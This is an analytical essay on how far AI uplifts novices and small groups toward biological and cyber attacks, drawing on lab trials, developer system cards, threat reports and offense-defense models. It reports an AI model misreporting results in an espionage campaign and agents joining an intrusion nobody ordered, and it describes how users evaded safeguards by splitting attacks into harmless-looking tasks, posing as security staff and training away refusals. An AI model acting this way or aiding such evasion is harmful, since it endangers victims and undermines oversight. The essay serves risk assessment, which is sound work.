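*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Its 57 participants, some with science backgrounds, worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or somewhat more than threefold.

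On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have scored higher with more time. But their time limit cannot explain the main result, that novices did far better with AI than without it.

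The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, experts scored 33 per cent, and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. The novices evidently overruled good answers or asked poor questions.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, where novices scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on that problem, and they think this removed most of what AI could have helped with, which was finding the right information. They also report mistakes in how they ran the test, so this is only weak evidence.

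### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far in which novices did the physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, each had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

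Participants were asked to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure genetic material. Together these tasks resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task, but not how to reach it or which of the supplies to use. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

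The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three of the central tasks: cells, DNA and virus.

| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks, actual | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| All three, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three, as experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
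| Growing cells, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main measure, which could easily be due to chance. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 per cent. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the combined analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because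 the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

The trial was much too small for such low success rates. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as much as the numbers support.

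### What it can show about newer models

The trial tested models released between early 2025 and August 2025. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, trial co-author Luca Righetti explains why such evidence always arrives late. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly.

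Higher scores on knowledge tests do not by themselves show that a repeat of the trial would turn out differently. One of the models in the trial, o3, had already outscored 94 per cent of virologists on the troubleshooting test, yet novices who could consult it were no more likely to finish than those who could not.

A better reason to expect a change is that much of the AI's advice was wrong. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and supplies, so participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the right ones about as often as those without it. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND examined participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer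 models probably make fewer of these mistakes, and users are learning how to question the models. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or hide their work, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But they had only about 156 hours each and could not study at home, while a determined attacker might spend years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

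No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to have been completed by October 2026, though the AI developer Reflection has started some. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study of whether releasing its new model, Beam, would add to the help already available. Novices planned, on paper, how to reconstruct a virus with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from China. Reflection says that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A small study would probably miss a difference that mattered, so finding no significant difference cannot show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

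### Does hands-on skill still stop novices?

Novices in the trial mostly failed even with expert advice on a screen, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge predicts. The writer Abi Olvera makes the same argument about AI in *Tacit Knowledge*. She says that even moving liquid from one container to another can take a student more than fifty attempts. If the need for such practice is the main obstacle, an AI system that finds and explains instructions removes only a smaller one.

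Zhang and colleagues think AI may already be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. But they tested only work on a computer, so their results cannot establish this. They call AI's effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the two studies together suggest that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

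The trial also contains evidence against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the novices without AI succeeded within eight weeks with no teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to learn from video than from text, and AI systems that can watch someone work and correct them might convey more of it than the chatbots of 2025 did.

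Sceptics sometimes underestimate how much access to information matters. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio contrasts typing a question and getting a complete answer with searching for the pieces and probably failing. Most people give up on a hard search, so they may never find information that has been public for decades.

People who disagree about whether novices will remain blocked are partly arguing about different steps. In the trial, people with AI did best at growing cells, for which the models gave usable step-by-step instructions. They did no better at assembling DNA, which required exact sequences that the models got wrong. Better models could fix the sequence errors without improving anyone's manual skill. Newer models could therefore change the result soon if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but would probably change it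 slowly if poor manual skill was.

### What developers say about their 2026 models

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new ones.

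Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers one model released in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block risky requests, and a few vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called the second decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

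Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had reached CB-1, so its June classification was partly a precaution. The classification is therefore compatible with the laboratory trial, which also could not rule out a useful amount of help. In September 2026 Anthropic was firmer about the successor, Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model had CB-1 abilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

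OpenAI's framework has a similar pair of levels. A model counts as High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats, and as Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks, as High for biology. It did this as a precaution, as it had no definite evidence that the system could help novices that much. It treated GPT-5 the same way the following month.

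The strongest evidence in Anthropic's June document comes from an exercise with a beneficial aim. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of them specialized in plant disease. Outside graders ranked two of the three non-specialist teams above all three specialist teams. They also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The average was 72.5 days, or about 36 times as long at eight hours a day.

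Anthropic suggests that its model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This may be true, but there were only six teams, and a random ranking would have put non-specialists in the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The time saved is also an estimate, since no team did the work without AI. The result was a plan that nobody carried out.

These are self-assessments. Outside experts graded some of the work, but the company chooses the tests, sets the threshold, can change it, and decides whether a model has reached it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic redefined CB-2 earlier in 2026. He says the old definition covered models that could significantly help people trying to make new weapons, while the new one covers only models that replace scarce world-class experts, which is harder to meet. His objection matters because Anthropic's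 June statement about "well-resourced threat actors" seems to describe capabilities that meet the old definition.

MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September judgement, points out that Anthropic's assessments now concentrate on what its models do for experts, because the company already treats several of them as past CB-1, the first threshold. That is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it gives the company less reason to find out how much its models help novices.

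Developers may have a commercial reason to play down a danger that would force them to restrict a product, or to play it up to make the product sound powerful. Their actions are somewhat better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including those from honest researchers. This probably drove away customers, so the company's concern was presumably sincere, though it could still have been mistaken.

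### Novices or experts?

Some evidence suggests that people with more expertise gain more from AI. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy and the students' scored 0.25 higher, though neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's chemistry tests in 2026, the model was also more useful to people with more expertise. It made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up, so users had to check its figures, which a novice would struggle to do.

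In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, novices gained enough to overtake experts on several tests. Experts have less room to improve on a test of existing knowledge. The two findings are compatible if AI gives novices textbook knowledge that experts already have, and gives experts speed and ideas in fields next to their own. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that AI agents let people use specialized biology programs they couldn't otherwise run, and let experts use those programs to test far more designs.

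Even if each expert gains more from AI, novices could add more to the risk because there are so many of them. Suppose AI raised the chance of succeeding at some task from 10 to 30 per cent for 10,000 experts and from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent for a million novices. Each group would then have 2,000 more people able to do the task. There is little evidence on how much experts gain, because nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial of AI with them. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and their work is harder to score.

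### From test scores to a yearly risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report (Righetti, 2025), proposes a way to estimate how much more likely an epidemic becomes from a finding such as that AI helps ten more graduates in a hundred to make a virus. The method covers only epidemics that an individual or a very small group causes with an engineered virus, so it leaves out attacks by states and diseases that do not spread.

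Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the police and other obstacles, the share of capable people who would try in a given year, the share of attempts that would start an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill. He then asks what would change if AI became good enough to coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. He would count AI as good enough at coaching if, in a randomized trial, it enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a complex virus.

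| Type of person | Number | Could make a virus, now | With AI | Would try each year, per million able, now | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Everyone else he counts | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On these figures, 30,000 biologists, 200,000 graduates and 200,000 others could make a virus now. Multiplying the size of each group by its members' willingness to try gives 0.017 attempts a year, or one every 59 years. With AI, it gives 0.19, or about one every five years. Some of these people would be stopped, and Righetti assumes that one in five of the remaining attempts would start an epidemic, killing about 2.5 million people. After allowing for uncertainty in each quantity, he estimates that AI would raise the yearly chance of such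 an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

His 90 per cent intervals for the chance are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent now and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with AI. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave somewhat lower central estimates, from 0.1 per cent a year now to 0.6 with AI. Because the reviewers had just read the same analysis, their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

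Righetti's starting risk is far below the one that Sotos's larger count implies. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could both make a virus and get past the obstacles. A yearly risk of 0.15 per cent is then about one in 59 million per person, compared with Sotos's one in a million.

AI also changes who makes most of the attempts in this model. Without subtracting people who are stopped, biologists with doctorates make about half of the attempts now. With AI they make only about a tenth, and graduates in other sciences make most of them. Righetti assumes that the biologists are ten times as likely as those graduates to try now, and five times as likely with AI. Amodei takes the opposite view, that specialists are the less dangerous group. If the graduates were as willing as the biologists, the number of attempts with AI would be nearly four times as high.

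The trial by Hong and colleagues measured something close to the first of Righetti's conditions and found no gain on its main measure. It does not quite rule out a gain of ten percentage points, because the top of its interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6 per cent, or about 17 per cent. But even a ten-point gain would not have met Righetti's condition, because the trial's separate tasks and harmless virus were easier than what he has in mind. A larger trial could settle how many graduates can do the work, but it could not measure how many would want to.

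## Can AI agents do the work of a team?

The trials of AI assistance so far have mostly tested advice. Novices in the Massachusetts laboratory could ask an AI system what to do, but they had to do the work themselves. An AI *agent*, which carries out a long task on its own, using software and checking the results as it goes, could take over some of that work.

AI that gives advice increases the number of people able to carry out an attack, whereas AI that does the work reduces the number an attack requires. An agent that taught its user nothing could still replace the people a plot needs, which would remove the risk that one of them reveals it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid technological change, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers could compress decades of progress into years, and it lists new weapons of mass destruction among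 the likely dangers.

### One criminal and seventeen organizations

Cybercrime is the best-documented case, because a company that runs AI agents on its own computers can see what customers do with them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The agent broke into networks, chose what to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the demands, usually for $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team.

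The criminal had given the agent a file of preferred methods, so they were probably not a beginner. Anthropic doesn't say how many organizations they could have attacked without AI, or how many victims paid.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to attack, and decided what to take. In one example the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

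If AI really does 80 to 90 per cent of the work, one person can do what used to take five to ten. The simple model of secrecy assumes that each person adds a 2 per cent risk of exposure per month, which gives a year-long plot by twelve people about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret. Cutting the plot's labour by 80 to 90 per cent would raise that chance to between 56 and 75 per cent.

The percentage probably overstates how many people the agents replaced. Anthropic inferred it partly from the volume and speed of requests, which reached several a second, and a human team would not have tried nearly as many things. The model also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and labelled public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Checking them takes skill, which is a problem for a beginner working alone. The campaign is also weak evidence about what individuals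 could do with agents, because a well-funded group ran it and seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards.

The third report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is closer to the question. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

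Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks more broadly at 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though the score is Anthropic's own and better detection may explain some of the rise. Of the 832 accounts, 69 per cent used AI to develop tools, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Most of them were therefore using AI more to make tools than to do the work of a team.

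### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete a whole attack on a simulated company network without human help. One test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has since built harder tests.

| Result published | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
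| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

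Chance could easily explain the difference between three and six successes in ten, but not the difference between none and all. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the last network had stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault.

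Long tasks can go from nearly impossible to routine quickly because small gains in reliability at each step compound. If each of 32 steps succeeded independently with the same probability, an agent would need 96.3 per cent reliability at each step to have a 30 per cent chance of finishing, and 98.4 per cent to have a 60 per cent chance. On a 100-step task, the same improvement would raise the chance of finishing from about 2 to 20 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry failed steps.

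The tests were easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that no human defenders were watching and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

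### From theft to killing

Cyberattacks have killed very few people. After criminals disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals in June 2024, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. German prosecutors examined the death of a woman whose ambulance was sent to another city during a 2020 attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital, but they could not show that the delay had killed her.

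Individual cases miss most of the harm, because hospitals rarely know which patients would have lived without the attack. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that it had killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021, or about seven to eleven a year. No single cyberattack appears to have killed many people.

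Part of the reason is motive, since extortionists want payment and spies want secrets, and neither gains much from killing. The record is therefore weak evidence of what someone who wanted deaths could do. But a computer intrusion can kill only through something physical, such as a hospital or a power grid, whose operators can often limit the damage. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

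Other ways of killing require physical work from the attacker. Suppose 60 per cent of the labour in a twelve-person, year-long plot is physical and AI does the rest. In the model of secrecy, the chance of staying undetected rises only from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that AI will speed up research in mathematics and computing more than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

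Software already directs some weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) describes Ukrainian units in which one operator picks a target and a group of drones coordinates the strike. This reduces the number of people needed for each attack, but an army supplies the drones, and nobody has yet reported fully autonomous swarms in combat.

### Small wars and catastrophic terrorism

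Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars that are not between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. They treat expected harm as the rate of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the harm done by each success. If all three rose by half, expected harm would be 3.4 times as high (1.5³). They judge how likely each term is to rise, but don't estimate by how much. Their judgments use the British government's scale, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90.

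| Cause | More attempts | More successes | More harm per success | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spreading from war zones | Unlikely, now and later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
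| AI-enabled coordination between groups | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Low |

They argue that AI can help plotters keep their plans secret as well as give them knowledge. A manual cannot answer questions, and a human mentor might be an informant. An AI system can answer questions without the plotter "ever exposing the plot to another person". They note that several attackers in 2025 used AI while planning, including those behind the New Orleans truck attack and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, California. There is little evidence that AI made their attacks more successful than older methods would have.

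They also give reasons to expect limited harm. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks, because people still had to get materials, build a device and deploy it unnoticed. Current agents cannot by themselves get round checks on chemical purchases or place a device inside a guarded building. But in laboratories, agents have designed chemical experiments and run them on robotic equipment. If such robots became cheap and widely available, agents could do some of the physical work too.

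The argument about coordination is weaker. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups through training, money and weapons, and Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten this by handling communication and logistics. But they know of no case in which AI has enabled cooperation that wasn't possible before. Much of the difficulty is knowing whom to trust, and finding a partner quickly with AI doesn't rule out that the partner is working for the police. More cooperation also wouldn't reduce the number of people involved.

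The best evidence offered on skill also concerns people rather than AI systems. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. An attacker who learns this way has to travel and deal with others, and an AI system is supposed to remove those risks.

### What the company can see

Using an AI system run by a company is less private than working alone. The company can train the system to refuse requests, keep records of what users ask, close accounts and call the police. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in these campaigns and, in the espionage case, told the authorities and affected organizations. In September 2026 it also said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, an American radio station.

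Even weak monitoring of this kind could matter. In the model of secrecy, a company that caught about 4 per cent of plots each month would put a lone user at as much risk as two human accomplices would. If it caught 10 per cent each month, someone planning alone with AI for a year would have about a 22 per cent chance of keeping the plot secret, compared with 48 per cent for three people working without AI. The companies publish the cases they catch, but nobody counts the ones they miss, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rate.

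Users can fool these systems for a while. In the espionage campaign, the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. People can also work on a plot without knowing it, as some of Aum's helpers did, but they may become suspicious after months, whereas an AI system can begin each session with no memory of the last. The company can look across sessions, and it eventually detected the campaign because it had gone on so long. By then the attackers had broken into several organizations. Detecting an attack afterward can limit a theft, but it would be far less useful against an attack that killed people the first time.

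Records also identify only an account, which someone other than its owner may be using. In one 2026 case, criminals used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A model's refusal is easier to get around than a person's in one respect, because a trick that works once may work on every copy of the model until the company fixes it, whereas a plotter has to persuade each human recruit separately. But the company can also fix every copy at once.

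A plotter who replaces accomplices with AI agents may still face a version of the terrorist leader's problem of controlling subordinates. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions several recent incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI systems, including one in July 2026 in which hundreds of agents joined an intrusion that nobody had ordered. An agent that attacks the wrong target could attract the police.

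Open-weight models lack most of the protection that a company provides, because the developer sees no requests and users can often train away the model's refusals. These models lag behind the best commercial ones, but a plotter needs only one that is good enough for the task. Anthropic says that free software for running AI agents through an attack, stage by stage, now reproduces much of what the 2025 espionage group had to build.

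A plotter with a private AI model still has to get materials and equipment from suppliers, who may report him, as one did in Texas in 2011.

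## Do defences spread as fast as the means of attack?

The argument that small groups will be able to kill millions assumes that protection will not improve fast enough. But the science that helps attackers also produces vaccines, security software and detectors. Whether these defences keep up with the threat depends on how fast they spread, because a vaccine in a laboratory freezer or a software fix that nobody has installed protects no one.

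### Why defenders usually get new tools first

Clancy gives the best-developed case that defence stays ahead. New capabilities start out expensive and get cheaper, so large organizations have them years before individuals do. Most people don't want to hurt others, so groups that want to cause mass harm tend to be small. They also have to recruit in secret, whereas a vaccine company can advertise jobs, raise money and ask specialists anywhere to check its work. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech each employ thousands of people. The amateurs who tried to make their own COVID vaccines needed a fair number of experts, used older methods or got weaker results.

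Clancy turns this into a small model. The stock of capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them protects people, a share o helps attackers, and small groups get each one T years after large organizations. If large organizations have A capabilities today, small groups have A/(1 + g)^T. Assuming that large organizations only defend and only small groups attack, the ratio of safe to offensive capabilities is:

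sA ÷ [oA/(1 + g)^T] = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T

With growth of 3 per cent a year and a delay of 20 years, the ratio is 1.8 times what it would be if everyone got everything at once. With growth of 5 per cent and the same delay, it is 2.7 times. In this model, faster science therefore always improves the ratio, even if it produces far more offensive than protective capabilities.

Clancy then supposes that AI gives small groups immediate access to a share x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The multiplier (1 + g)^T becomes 1/[x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T]. In the 3 per cent example, it falls from 1.8 to 1.3 if x is a half, and to 1.05 if x is nine-tenths. Faster science still helps as long as x is below one, but only slightly when x is close to one.

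The model gives every capability equal weight, so a hundred protective inventions outweigh one offensive invention that could kill a billion people, even if none of the hundred stops it. The model also treats having a defence as the same as using it. If protection takes D years to reach the people who need it after a large organization first has it, the multiplier becomes (1 + g)^(T − D). Defenders keep an advantage only if D is shorter than T, and if D is longer, faster science makes the ratio worse. AI may shorten T a great deal without shortening D much, because D depends on factories, budgets and people's willingness to be vaccinated.

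*Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarizes Maxwell Tabarrok's point that people have become far more capable of both attack and defence in computing and biology over the past century. Attacks have not become much more common relative to how widely people use the technology. This is somewhat reassuring because it is good evidence about ordinary attacks, but it is weak evidence about a rare and enormous one.

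### When both sides spend more

Cheaper technology also lets attackers and defenders do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both increase their effort by the same proportion.

One of their examples is the search for software flaws that the program's makers don't know about. Suppose a program has ten such flaws. Each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If each side finds D flaws, the attacker has D × (10 − D)/10 useful ones on average. That is 0.9 when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

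Land war can follow the same pattern. France's Maginot Line of forts did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, an attack fails at any point the defender has protected as well as possible. Second, with enough money, the defender can protect every point that well. Third, the attacker can find weak points until then. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points. Missile defence at sea probably doesn't meet the second condition because interceptors get in each other's way, so larger salvos on both sides would keep helping the attacker.

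Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to later work, but their conditions suggest why crowds are hard to protect. No government can fully guard every street, shop and concert, so an attacker willing to target any crowd can always find a gap. Airports are easier to protect because every passenger has to go through one of a few checkpoints.

In software, how much defenders gain by fixing flaws depends on how often attackers find the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers had rarely done so, in which case fixing the flaws achieves little. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when they search by hand, which would help defenders. Their simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them constantly, so defenders would have to find most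 flaws faster than new ones appear.

### Cheaper AI and better AI

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply similar reasoning to AI models. Training a model to recognize images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a given ability (the *access effect*), and the same money buys a better model (the *performance effect*). They adapted both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), a paper on models that learn from less data.

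The companies that spend the most should therefore be the first to encounter most dangerous abilities. They can warn others and use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them.

Nobody has to train a model that a company has already published, but the lead would last for years if everyone had to train their own. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold a year, and Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At those rates, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 a little under five years later.

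A lead in performance also helps defenders less in some fields than in others. If a weaker model already does everything an attacker needs, the defender's better one may add little. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that better models don't help enough. Even a very capable model of proteins, they argue, may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. The biggest companies also might not be the first to develop a specialized biology model. By the same account, an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same period.

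### Choosing to speed up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to help defences keep up with attack in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He would speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as those for cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and secure software, without trying to change the pace of technology as a whole. He calls this *d/acc*, where the d can stand for "defensive" or "decentralized". He argues that where defence is easy, people can live safely without a powerful authority watching everyone. His programme is therefore an alternative to the global policing that Bostrom considers.

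In Clancy's terms, Buterin wants to raise s relative to o, which assumes that people can tell protective inventions from dangerous ones in advance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that the academic literature on war largely contradicts this. According to the post, that literature holds that technologies don't necessarily favour attack or defence by nature, that anti-missile defences can make war more likely, and that peace comes from statecraft. The post makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology.

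The missile example has little bearing on small groups. Missile defences alarm a rival state because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. A lone attacker has no such ability, and cleaner air in a school doesn't threaten anyone. Buterin's programme has a more ordinary weakness, which is funding. Clean air in one building also protects people whom its occupants would otherwise have infected elsewhere, so the building's owner has too little reason to pay for it.

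### The trouble with epidemics

Amodei expects little from defence in biology, at least for now. A disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and deliver it to huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely quickly, much of the damage will be done before their response takes effect.

In many places, COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days in early 2020, before restrictions. At that rate, 1,000 infections would become 80 million, or 1 per cent of humanity, in about seven weeks. A real epidemic would slow down as people stayed at home and as distance and borders limited its spread. But early detection gains little time by itself when cases double that fast. Spotting the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 1,000 would give about ten more days.

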